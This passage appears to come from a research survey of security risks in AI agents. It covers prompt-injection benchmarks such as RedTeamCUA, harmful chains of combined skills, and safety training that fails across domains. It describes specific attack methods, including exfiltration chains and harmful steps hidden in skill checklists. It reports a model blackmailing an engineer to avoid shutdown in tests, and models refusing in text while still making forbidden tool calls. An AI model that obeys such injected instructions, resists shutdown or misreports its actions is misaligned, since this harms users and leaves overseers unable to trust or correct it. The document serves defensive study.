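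According to Willison, developers have usually responded to such reports by blocking the route by which data could leave. Blocking every route is hard for a general-purpose agent, since any tool that requests a web address, loads an image or shows the user a link can carry data out. Willison also warns that people who combine tools from several suppliers can't rely on any supplier to block these routes for them. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying until an attack gets through.

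An attack can also do harm without stealing anything. Suppose an installation guide contains an instruction to delete the user's documents, and an agent with a terminal obeys it. The agent needs only to read untrusted content and be able to change things. It doesn't have to read private data or send anything out, so cutting off its network access after it has read the guide would not save the documents. In the example of the bank's phone number, the agent needs even less, because the harm comes from the user acting on a false answer.

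Willison offered the trifecta as a warning about stolen data, so it doesn't cover every risk. An agent that lacks one of the three features can still be dangerous. The later Rule of Two tries to narrow this gap by counting the ability to change things alongside the ability to communicate with the outside.

### RedTeamCUA: from the web to the computer and back

In *REDTEAMCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested attacks aimed at both theft and destruction on computer-use agents, which read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Earlier test environments generally covered either websites or the operating system, so they could not safely follow an attack from one to the other. The team's sandbox combines them. It connects a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system, with a terminal, files and a browser, to private copies of three web services: a forum like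 Reddit, a chat service like Slack, and a file-sharing service like Google Drive. If an agent damages the machine, the researchers can restore it from a snapshot.

The team wrote nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software with help from a forum post, and 24 goals for an attacker. They produced each pairing in four versions, with a vague or a detailed request from the user and with the attacker's instruction in plain language or in code:

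$$9 \times 24 \times 4 = 864 \text{ cases}$$

The attacker could add text only where a site lets visitors write, and could not see the user's request. However, the injected text always matched the kind of task the agent was doing, so the results come from conditions that favoured the attacker.

The attacks follow two paths. In a web-to-computer attack, text on a website leads the agent to damage the user's machine, for example by deleting security settings, stopping a service or filling the disk with junk files. In a web-to-computer-to-web attack, the agent also has to put a local file on the web, by sending it in a chat, uploading it to a shared folder or posting it on the forum.

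Liao and colleagues used two measures. For the attack success rate, a script checked whether the damage had happened, and an attack counted if it succeeded in at least one of three runs. For the attempt rate, GPT-4o read the trajectory and judged whether the agent had tried to achieve the attacker's goal. The gap between the two rates comes largely from agents that tried to carry out the attack but lacked the skill to finish it. In the main test, the agents started on the page with the injection, so that failing to reach the page would not count as resisting the attack.

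| Agent | Attack success rate | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2% | 74.4% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 30.9% | 47.8% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 14.1% |

Operator, an early OpenAI agent, resisted attacks best because it asked the user before critical actions and paused when it suspected an injection. The researchers assumed that the user would stop the attack each time Operator asked or paused. When they instead assumed an inattentive user who approved everything, attacks succeeded four times as often.

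Attacks that the trifecta does not cover worked best. No agent completed a theft on the forum or the file-sharing service, though many tried. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted half of the thefts on the file-sharing service, but 60% of the attacks there on the integrity of data or settings succeeded against it. Liao and colleagues attributed the difference to the difficulty of theft, since deleting a folder takes one command and stealing a file takes several steps. They predicted that more capable agents would complete more of the thefts they attempted.

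A further test supports the point that greater capability can make attacks more successful. The team took 50 cases that had worked especially well and made the agents start from the beginning and find the injected page themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attack in 50% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 83% (38 of the 46 cases with a result). Sonnet 3.7 failed to reach the injected page in 15 cases, and Opus 4.5 in two. Because the cases were hand-picked, the 83% is not comparable with the 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the full set.

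Claude Opus 4.6 broke the trend, with an attack success rate of 50%. It recognised the injection in 25 of the 50 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25, so all of its improvement came from better recognition rather than from failing to complete attacks. Added defences helped less. Two detection systems tested on the same 50 cases caught at most 30% of the injections, and a standing instruction to watch for injections left success rates near 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Operator with an inattentive user.

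### Injection rates for newer models

Anthropic has replaced all the Claude models in these tests with stronger ones, and its published injection rates have fallen steeply. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview includes Opus 4.6 for comparison, which links its results to those from RedTeamCUA. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the rates as follows, with ranges covering two settings for how long the model reasons before acting.

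| Model | Computer use, single attempt | Browser, no added safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8–20.0% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0–14.4% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.39–0.43% | 0.68% | 0.00% |

Later cards describe models at or near this level. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety, and that it achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), citing the same card, reports that attackers who adapt their methods succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 in its agent safety tests was in resistance to injection, across coding, computer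 use and browsing.

In computer use, single attack attempts succeeded about 40 times as often against Opus 4.6 as against Mythos Preview, so an agent built on a current model would probably do far better on RedTeamCUA than the ones Liao and colleagues tested. How much better is uncertain, because Anthropic used different attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 50% of the hand-picked cases, but in under about 20% of Anthropic's.

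A low rate per attempt also matters less if attackers can try often. If each attempt succeeded with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.0043$, a hundred attempts would give the attacker about a 35% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist a near copy, which lowers the chance, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises it. Either way, an attacker who can post on thousands of pages or email thousands of users doesn't need a high success rate.

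Researchers have also continued to find successful attacks on released products. In August 2026 Zenity Labs presented attacks on AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, including some attacks that required no click from the user, according to OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026). An injection rate measures only how often the model follows injected instructions, so it would not have revealed the flaw in Codex's browser, where a page's own code read the disk after the developer clicked a link.

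## How harmless tools combine into a harmful sequence

Suppose a user installs two skills. One only reads files on the user's computer, and the other sends whatever text it receives to a web address. A reviewer who rejects any skill that can both read files and send data out will approve both. But an agent with both skills can use the first to read a file into its context and the second to send the contents out, leaking a file that neither skill could leak alone.

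This is composition risk in its smallest form. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, describe it with sets. If $C(A)$ is the set of things that skill $A$ can do, then

$$C(A) = \{\text{read}\}, \quad C(B) = \{\text{send}\}, \quad C(A) \cup C(B) = \{\text{read}, \text{send}\}$$

The reviewer checked $C(A)$ and $C(B)$ separately, but the agent works with their union, which breaks the rule.

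Larger examples look just as ordinary. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill that copies a user's access keys into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service, on the assumption that the folder holds only diagnostic files. In the paper's scenario, an attacker's web page prompts the agent to run one skill after the other. Even without an attacker, a user could publish the keys by making a backup and then asking for help with a bug.

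An agent can also combine information in harmful ways without any tool sending it anywhere. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) deals with tasks in which several tools each return something innocuous, but the agent can infer a sensitive fact about the user from the combined results. For instance, a calendar might show a weekly appointment at a street address, and a web search might show that the address belongs to a cancer clinic. General-purpose agents are especially exposed to this risk because their tools cover unrelated parts of a person's life.

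### The path-risk model

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of how harmless skills can combine to cause harm, along with a set of tests called SCR-Bench (SCR stands for skill composition risk). The model is a graph whose points are an agent's skills. An arrow runs from one skill to another if the output of the first can affect whether or how the agent uses the second. The arrows depend on the task. For example, a skill that lists files connects to a skill that writes reports when the user wants a report on what is in a folder, but not when the user only wants to find a photo.

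A path is a sequence of skills that follows the arrows. The risk of one path is

$$r = a \times q$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent takes the path in a given task, and $q$ is the chance of harm once it has. Suppose the agent reads a file and sends its contents out in 40% of tasks of some kind, and that 30% of those transfers expose something private. Then

$$r = 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$$

so about 12 tasks in 100 end in a leak. If a change to the agent makes it take the path in only 10% of tasks, the risk falls to $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. If the user instead moves most private files out of the agent's reach, so that only 5% of transfers expose anything, the risk falls to $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$. Making both changes gives $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, and if either factor is zero, so is the risk.

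Lowering $a$ can also block useful work, because users often install a file reader and a sender in order to send files. Lowering $q$ leaves the path open but makes it less dangerous.

*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) measured something close to the two factors in attacks that used planted text. With one agent framework, GPT-5.4 completed the chain of skills in 25.8% of cases and caused the harm in 15.2%, so its $q$ was about 0.59. DeepSeek-V4 completed the chain in 64.1% and caused the harm in 45.6%, so its $q$ was about 0.71. DeepSeek-V4 caused the harm three times as often, mostly because it completed the chain more often.

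An agent with many skills can combine them into many possible paths. Xie and colleagues estimate the chance $R$ that at least one of $N$ paths leads to harm as $R = 1 - (1 - \bar{r})^N$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average risk per path. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success over repeated injection attempts. Twenty skills form $20 \times 19 = 380$ ordered pairs, so an average risk of only 0.001 per pair would make $R$ about 32%. Xie and colleagues offer this only as a rough estimate. It probably overstates how fast the risk grows as skills are added. An agent takes only a few paths in any task, so each added skill should lower $\bar{r}$. Long paths are also harder to complete. In tests by Liu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 55.4% of the time with chains of three skills but only 21.8% with chains of six.

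### Capability flow, trust transfer and authorization confusion

SCR-Bench covers three mechanisms by which one skill's output can make a later step harmful.

In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, a file-audit skill might list a folder of payroll records, and a skill that manages access might then share that folder with the whole company. Neither skill could have done this alone, because the audit skill cannot change anything and the access skill would not have had the folder's name.

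In trust transfer, a favorable result from an earlier skill makes a dangerous step look safe. For example, an agent might install a harmful package because a security-review skill reported that the package passed its checks.

In authorization confusion, the agent treats advice as permission. For example, if an advisory skill outputs that a payment request "appears documented", the agent might approve the payment as if a manager had signed off on it.

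Xie and colleagues ran all the tests with mock files, services and approvals. They counted a trial only if the harmful outcome occurred in this mock setup, so describing a risky action was not enough. The table gives averages across models.

| Mechanism | Scale | Comparison condition | Test condition | Range across models in the test condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 9 models, 150 cases | 0.0% with the finding skill alone, about 1.4% with the acting skill alone | 33.6% with both | 0.0–91.5% |
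| Trust transfer | 5 models, 401 trials each | 1.10% with no endorsement | 83.89% after an endorsement | 25.19–100% |
| Authorization confusion | 10 models, 118 cases | 15.7% with unrelated context | 27.0% with related context, 34.0% with strong advice | 7.1–81.9% and 7.3–88.4% |

The capability-flow result is the clearest case of harm from combining skills. The 33.6% average comes from requests in ordinary task language that did not tell the agent to chain the skills. Explicitly describing the chain raised the average only to 35.9%, so most of the agents that would connect the skills did so without being told. The near-zero baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trial counted only if the agent found a target and then acted on that same target, which an agent with only one of the two skills could hardly do.

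Harm rates also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With both skills, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 1.3%, slightly less than with the acting skill alone. Newer models were not reliably safer: GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1% of trials, compared with only 4.4% for the older GPT-5.4.

Trust transfer had the largest effect. Four of the five models never installed the harmful package without an endorsement. When a reviewer endorsed it, Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed it every time, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in more than 96% of trials, and Opus 4.6 in about a quarter. But the package was harmful and the endorsement was wrong, so not every part of these sequences was harmless. A person who trusted a mistaken safety certificate might well have done the same. The result is better evidence that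 agents trust reviewers too much than that safe tools become unsafe when combined.

The evidence for authorization confusion is weaker than the headline rise from 15.7% to 27.0% suggests. At the 27.0% level, the agent saw an ordinary description of a related task and no output from another skill, so that rise cannot come from combining skills. In 52 of the cases, Xie and colleagues also tested an advisory skill that supplied only plain findings:

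| What the agent saw first | Risky requests approved |
|---|---|
| Unrelated context | 14.6% |
| Plain findings from another skill | 18.4% |
| A related task description, with no other skill | 35.1% |
| Strong advice from another skill | 39.6% |

Plain findings raised approvals by about four points, far less than the task description did. Approvals were much higher with strong advice than with unrelated context, but only 4.5 points higher than with the task description. These models seem to approve risky requests more readily when the surrounding text makes the requests look like part of the job, whether or not that text comes from a skill.

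### How common risky combinations are

Xie and colleagues built their combinations for testing, so their results don't measure how many such combinations exist among the skills people install. Wang and colleagues looked for them in ClawHub, a public registry, using a measurement framework called SkillReact. They tried to download all 5,128 skills their crawler found there and obtained 1,520. A program then searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data out, using credentials and starting other programs.

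Ten combinations of these capabilities counted as forbidden. Reading files and sending data out is one. Another is the "dropper", which can use the network, write files and start programs, and so could download a malicious program and run it. On their own, 869 of the skills already had a forbidden combination. The other 651 passed, and they form

$$\frac{651 \times 650}{2} = 211{,}575 \text{ pairs}$$

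The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

Many of those flags were false alarms. The scanner matches words as well as code, so a skill whose documentation says it needs no access keys may count as one that uses them. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each flag, and a human auditor made the final judgment. After weighting for how common each combination is, the team estimated that 18.2% of flags were real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Reading files and sending data out is by far the most common combination, but only two of its 20 sampled flags were real.

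These two percentages measure different things. The 22.25% is a share of all pairs, while the 18.2% is a share of hits. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits because one pair can produce several. For example, a pair that can read files, use credentials and send data out matches three forbidden combinations.

| Figure | Share of what | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 22.25% | 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills | Pairs that the scanner flags |
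| 18.2% | 78,878 hits | Hits that a human auditor would judge real |
| 4.05% | 211,575 pairs | Pairs with a real risk, if all of a pair's hits are real or false together |
| 6.78% | 211,575 pairs | The most pairs with a real risk that the estimated number of real hits allows |

If 18.2% of the hits are real, there are about 14,400 real hits. Each risky pair has at least one, so there are at most about 14,400 risky pairs, or 6.78% of the total. This maximum is uncertain because it relies on a single auditor who saw both models' opinions before judging. The auditor never overruled the models in the 159 cases where they agreed. The models may have been right each time, or they may have influenced the auditor. These figures count pairs that could do harm, not how often an agent would take the path, so none of them estimates $r$.

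Studies that trace how data would move from one skill to another find far fewer problems. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, found only two dangerous combinations, and confirmed both with test attacks. One linked a skill that retrieves past conversations to a skill that posts messages on Slack. Their scanner detected 99.6% of the risky skill sets in SCR-Bench, so a generally weak scanner probably doesn't explain the low count. But an agent can carry text between almost any two skills through its context, so a method that looks for evidence of one skill passing data to another may miss some of these routes.

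*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) found 612 insecure chains among 13,598 ClawHub skills that had passed the registry's review. These skills form more than 92 million pairs, so insecure chains were rare, but attacks through them succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across nine combinations of agent software and model. A separate scanner that checks skills one at a time rated every skill safe in only 13.7% of the chains, so stricter review of individual skills might have prevented many of the others.

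### Does the combination cause the harm?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on a flagged combination. They gave three Claude models the text of the same real skill pairs, which matched the dropper pattern, and directly asked each model nine times to download and run a script. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one. Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

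This doesn't show whether the pair of skills made Haiku more likely to carry out the request. To separate the effect of the skills from that of the request, Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment with six models from other companies. They changed only the skills in the prompt and ran each model three times.

| Skills in the prompt | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
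| One skill from the dropper pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills, and no more often with the dangerous dropper pair than with an unrelated pair. If combining the skills had pushed the models towards harm, compliance should have been highest with the dropper pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination determines what an agent can do, and the model determines whether it happens. A model can agree to download a script without having the tools to do it, or refuse even when it has them.

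Several limits narrow what the result rules out. Each condition had only 18 runs, the models replied in text and had no tools, and no Claude model was tested. More importantly, the user asked for the harmful sequence outright. In the path-risk model, such a request largely determines $a$, because the agent doesn't have to find the path itself. People who worry about composition risk are mostly concerned with innocent requests, where the user doesn't ask for the harmful sequence and may not know it is possible.

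*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of unmodified public skills on innocent requests. Pairs whose functions complemented each other led to harm in 17.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for pairs chosen only for a related topic and 3.1% for random pairs. In one example, one skill loads a program's settings, including its access keys, and another forwards data to a web address. Zhou and colleagues chose the complementary pairs with particular harms in mind, so 17.0% is not the rate for skills that a typical user would install together. But the difference from random pairs is evidence that the combination of skills can affect whether harm occurs, as well as what harm is possible.

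Benign skills can make a model more willing to carry out a harmful request. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller models the same harmful requests with and without benign skills. On average, the skills raised both the share of runs with an unsafe action and the success rate on legitimate tasks by 10.3 percentage points. In one simulated household task, an agent refused to microwave a phone, but did so once it had general instructions for using appliances.

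How relevant the skills were to the task may explain the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues found unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs when the skills matched the task, 43.4% with random skills, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. On one model, removing the step-by-step procedures from matched skills also reduced unsafe actions. Wang and colleagues' dropper pairs had the capabilities needed for a download, but they combined a note-taking skill with calendar or utility skills, which would have given little guidance on running a downloaded script. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of instructions, not of particular pairs, so their result shows that skills can influence a model, but not that the combination is responsible.

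Agents can also do harm without added skills. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested three models without any skills on harmless but security-sensitive tasks. The models acted unsafely in 2.2% to 25.0% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. A study that reports only results with a combination of skills installed would wrongly attribute such cases to the combination.

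Whether combining tools adds risk therefore depends on the request and the model. When a user asks for something harmful, the best control experiment found no added effect from the dangerous pair. When the request is innocent, a combination can turn an ordinary task into a leak, and the capability-flow tests suggest that some models readily cause such leaks while others almost never do. Swapping the model behind an agent may change a company's risk more than removing a skill, even though the swap leaves the same combinations possible.

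### Checking combinations at installation

Changing the model doesn't remove a dangerous path, so Wang and colleagues also propose checking for new combinations whenever a user installs a skill. Their checker works as follows:

1. It combines the capabilities of all the skills already installed.
2. It adds the capabilities of the new skill.
3. It looks for forbidden combinations that the enlarged set has and the old set did not.
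4. If it finds a critical one, such as using credentials and sending data out, it blocks the installation. For a less serious one it gives a warning, and otherwise it allows the installation.

A separate mode compares the new skill with each installed skill and lists the risky pairs, along with the lines of text or code that led to each flag. Both modes took less than a millisecond per installation on the full collection of 1,520 skills.

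Accuracy is a bigger problem. The checker uses the same word and code patterns as the scanner, so if the audit is right, roughly four in five of the checker's hits would be false alarms. Users who see that many may learn to click past them. The checker also detects only the ten forbidden combinations, so it would miss other harms, such as an agent treating one skill's advice as permission.

The set-level check also becomes less useful as an agent gains abilities. The checker warns only when a new skill introduces a forbidden combination, so it never warns again about a combination the installed skills already include. More than half of the skills in the ClawHub sample contain a forbidden combination on their own. A general-purpose agent with a terminal can read and write files, use the network and start programs before its user installs anything. If the checker counts these built-in abilities,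 it has almost nothing left to warn about. If it ignores them, it will approve a file-reading skill for an agent that can already send email.

The list of risky pairs still works here, but it may become very long. Wang and colleagues also suggest isolating skills from each other, or asking the user to confirm when data passes from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill that can send it out. Such a confirmation depends on what the agent is doing, so it requires rules that apply to the whole sequence of tool calls while the agent runs.

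## Why safety training in one domain may not hold in another

In the tests of combined skills, some models almost never caused harm, while others caused it in most trials. Safety training probably accounts for much of that difference. Developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests and ignoring planted instructions, which makes it more likely to do both. A company that adds a terminal to an agent that behaves safely in a browser needs to know whether it will also behave safely in the terminal.

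Safety training in one domain may not hold in another because different rules can fit the same training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of chats in which it should refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a stranger's medical file. The model could learn never to help anyone obtain such a file, or it could learn only to write a refusal when a chat message resembles the ones in training. Both rules produce the right answers in chat, so nothing in the training favours the broader one. They lead to different behaviour only when the model has a tool that can open the file, because the second rule covers what the model writes and not how it uses tools.

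Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless consisted of chats without tool calls. In fictional tests where the model acted through tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that this behaviour was largely due to the gap in coverage, after considering whether other parts of the training had accidentally rewarded it. They hypothesise that outside the situations covered by safety training, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

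### The same models in a browser and in a coding agent

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in both settings. For the browser tests, Saban built eight websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and wrote 56 attacks by hand, such as hidden text, fake pop-ups and altered form labels. In one test, the user asked the agent to request leave on the staff portal, and the page showed a fake compliance notice with an instruction to add an employee number.

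Most of the benchmark's 793 episodes, each a single run of one task, reveal little about newer models. In 564 episodes, Saban gave single-step tasks to two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5% of the attacks in those episodes succeeded, nearly always because a message saying the task was already complete made the agent stop early.

In the main result, no attack succeeded in 140 multi-step episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Saban left out one banking task because the stored answer no longer matched the page. Including it gives 2 successful attacks in 158 episodes, and in both the agent only stopped early. Going by Saban's description of each stage, the 140 episodes also include four control runs without an attack. GPT-5.4 never finished the email task in ten tries, so the failed attacks there are weaker evidence that it resists them. Even if all 140 episodes had been failed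 attacks, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.6%.

For the coding tests, Saban used a companion benchmark called SkillBench. The agent loaded a skill file that contained a hidden harmful step, such as uploading a file of access keys. It then received an ordinary request, such as saving recent changes and sending them to the team's shared repository. A script simulated the terminal's output, and a language model judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful step.

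| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser attacks on multi-step tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious skills, most successful method | 100% (40 of 40) | 79% (79 of 100) |
| Malicious skills, all methods in the comparison | 33.3% (40 of 120) | 66.8% (227 of 340) |

The 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 is an average of three methods, one of which always worked while the other two never did. The successful method hid a harmful script in an eight-stage checklist of routine work. The most effective method against GPT-5.4 added the attacker's server as a backup location for the code, but it failed every time against Sonnet 4.6. Both averages therefore depend heavily on which methods Saban included, and neither is a typical rate for malicious skills.

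### Where the browser resistance comes from

An agent might resist attacks because its developer's standing instructions warn it about them, or because training has changed the model itself. To find out which, Saban ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure the effect. Saban compared four versions of the standing instructions. The first had no safety guidance, the second told the agent to follow any instructions or notices on the page, the third had ordinary safety warnings, and the fourth declared all page content untrusted.

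Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 each completed 24 runs across these versions. They finished every task and never carried out the attacker's goal. Sonnet 4 came closest when, under instructions to follow notices, it copied the placeholder "EMP-XXXX" into a form without giving a real employee number. Because the models still resisted when Saban removed the warnings, Saban concludes that the resistance lies in the models' weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. This conclusion is reasonable for these two Claude models and these attacks, but the ablation did not include GPT-5.4.

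The same weights gave very different results in the coding tests, so Saban argues that safety training is "domain-conditioned". On this view, developers have trained models heavily against browser attacks, which researchers test often, but much less against malicious skills.

### A web page and a skill file are different kinds of text

That inference has a weakness, because a user installs a skill for the agent to follow, whereas a web page is only material for it to read. A model that had learned a fully general rule to obey its user and anything its user installs, and to treat all other text as information, would ignore the web page and follow the skill in every domain. This would produce much the same results as Saban's. What the model learned would have carried over, but it would lack the separate ability to notice when instructions it has good reason to follow contain a step that harms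 its user.

Saban replies that both tests involve an innocent user and a hostile author, and that developers pick up skills from marketplaces and colleagues without knowing what is in them. Both threats are real, but that doesn't show that the model has equal reason to distrust both texts. The ablation is a better reply. In some runs, the Claude models had standing instructions to follow notices on the page, so those notices had the developer's backing, much as an installed skill has the user's. The models still didn't carry out the harmful ones. Authority may therefore not explain the whole difference, although only a fraction of the 48 runs used those instructions. A cleaner experiment would put the same malicious text in a web page and in a skill, and give both to the same agent.

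The attacks may also have differed in strength. Saban wrote many of the browser attacks from descriptions in papers by other researchers, who had mostly not released the exact wording that worked best. Safety training may already cover the phrases a person would think of. Saban also tried an automated attack that added random strings of text and kept whichever worked best. It failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack. Saban expects a fully trained attacking model to have a better chance.

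Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.6 vary widely with the choice of test. Saban cites a 1.29% success rate for browser attacks from the model's system card, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. But in the browser tests that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more than half the time without added safeguards. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore vulnerable to stronger attacks in the same domain, even though it resisted all of Saban's. More work may have gone into the skill attacks. The SkillBench release contains 54 numbered methods, from which the comparison uses three for Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-5.4. Part of the gap between the browser and coding results could exist because the browser attacks were weaker.

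Resistance also varied within the browser. Saban repeated part of an existing benchmark whose attacks the agent sees in screenshots. The two models started doing what the attacker wanted in 1 of 30 episodes with fake pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 with malicious chat messages and emails. Login pages usually stopped the agents before they could finish the attacker's task. The numbers are small, but they suggest that training may cover particular kinds of attack rather than a whole domain.

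These objections weaken Saban's explanation more than the practical warning. A buyer can't infer from a low attack success rate on web pages how the same model will treat an installed skill, and a general-purpose agent may use both in one task. Coding can be defended, as Claude Mythos 5's low injection rate there shows. But that rate covers prompt injection in general, so we can't tell from it how the model would handle a malicious skill that its user had chosen to install.

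### From refusing in words to refusing in action

Safety training may also fail to carry over from what a model writes to what it does. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models with mock tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. Most of the requests were harmful, and some used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around that training. The experiment produced 17,420 runs, excluding duplicates and errors.

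The GAP metric counts runs in which the model attempts a forbidden tool call but refuses the request in a final message that reveals no private data. For example, a model might request patient records and export them, then write that it must follow data protection rules. A system that checks only the text would record this as a safe refusal.

Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which a model refused a request in text but still made a forbidden tool call, even though its standing instructions told it to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. These cases made up about 5% of the runs with those instructions and occurred in all six models. The rate was higher when the instructions encouraged tool use. With that encouragement, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in text.

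Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. The benchmark scores the last message after all tool calls have finished, so a model may have opened a file before recognising that the request was improper and refusing to share the contents. In a third of the runs, software also blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. A model that then reported it could not provide the data might have counted as refusing. The 219 cases show that a refusal in text is an unreliable sign of what the agent has done, but they do not show that the model always decided one thing and did another.

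The standing instructions mattered much more here than in Saban's browser tests. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with safety instructions and 16% with instructions that encouraged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 95% to 74%. A developer who concluded from browser tests that instructions don't affect a model's safety could be wrong when the same model uses a records database.

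Claude also looked much safer than the other five models with neutral instructions, avoiding forbidden calls in 80% of runs compared with 21% to 33% for the others. However, it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs, and among runs with at least one call, the models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools rather than better judgement about which calls are allowed. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so counting only runs with at least one call leaves out many of the cases in which Claude behaved well.

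### The same request with and without tools

The GAP metric uses words and actions from a single run, so it can't show whether a model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote each of 768 requests as a chat message, as a request to an agent with tools, and as a request to an agent with tools in more pressing or manipulative wording, for a total of 2,304 prompts. Half of the 768 requests were for something harmful.

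Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe tool call when the model has tools:

$$\text{conditioned divergence} = \frac{\text{refused in chat and unsafe with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was about 52%. The measure excludes requests that the model accepted in chat, because there was no refusal to carry over.

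| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Conditioned divergence, ordinary wording | Conditioned divergence, pressing wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high, so a model's chat refusals are a poor guide to its tool calls. Low divergence doesn't necessarily show good judgement either. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe.

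The agent versions added tools and also changed the wording of the chat versions by naming specific tools, so some of the divergence may come from the new wording. Even in chat, models sometimes accept a reworded request they had refused. Comparing each refused message with a reworded chat version would have shown how much of the divergence comes from wording alone.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In each model, they identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless chat requests, and used its strength as a refusal signal. The signal was weaker with tools in every model except Llama, or four of the five. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. In a randomly chosen pair of one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run would have the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

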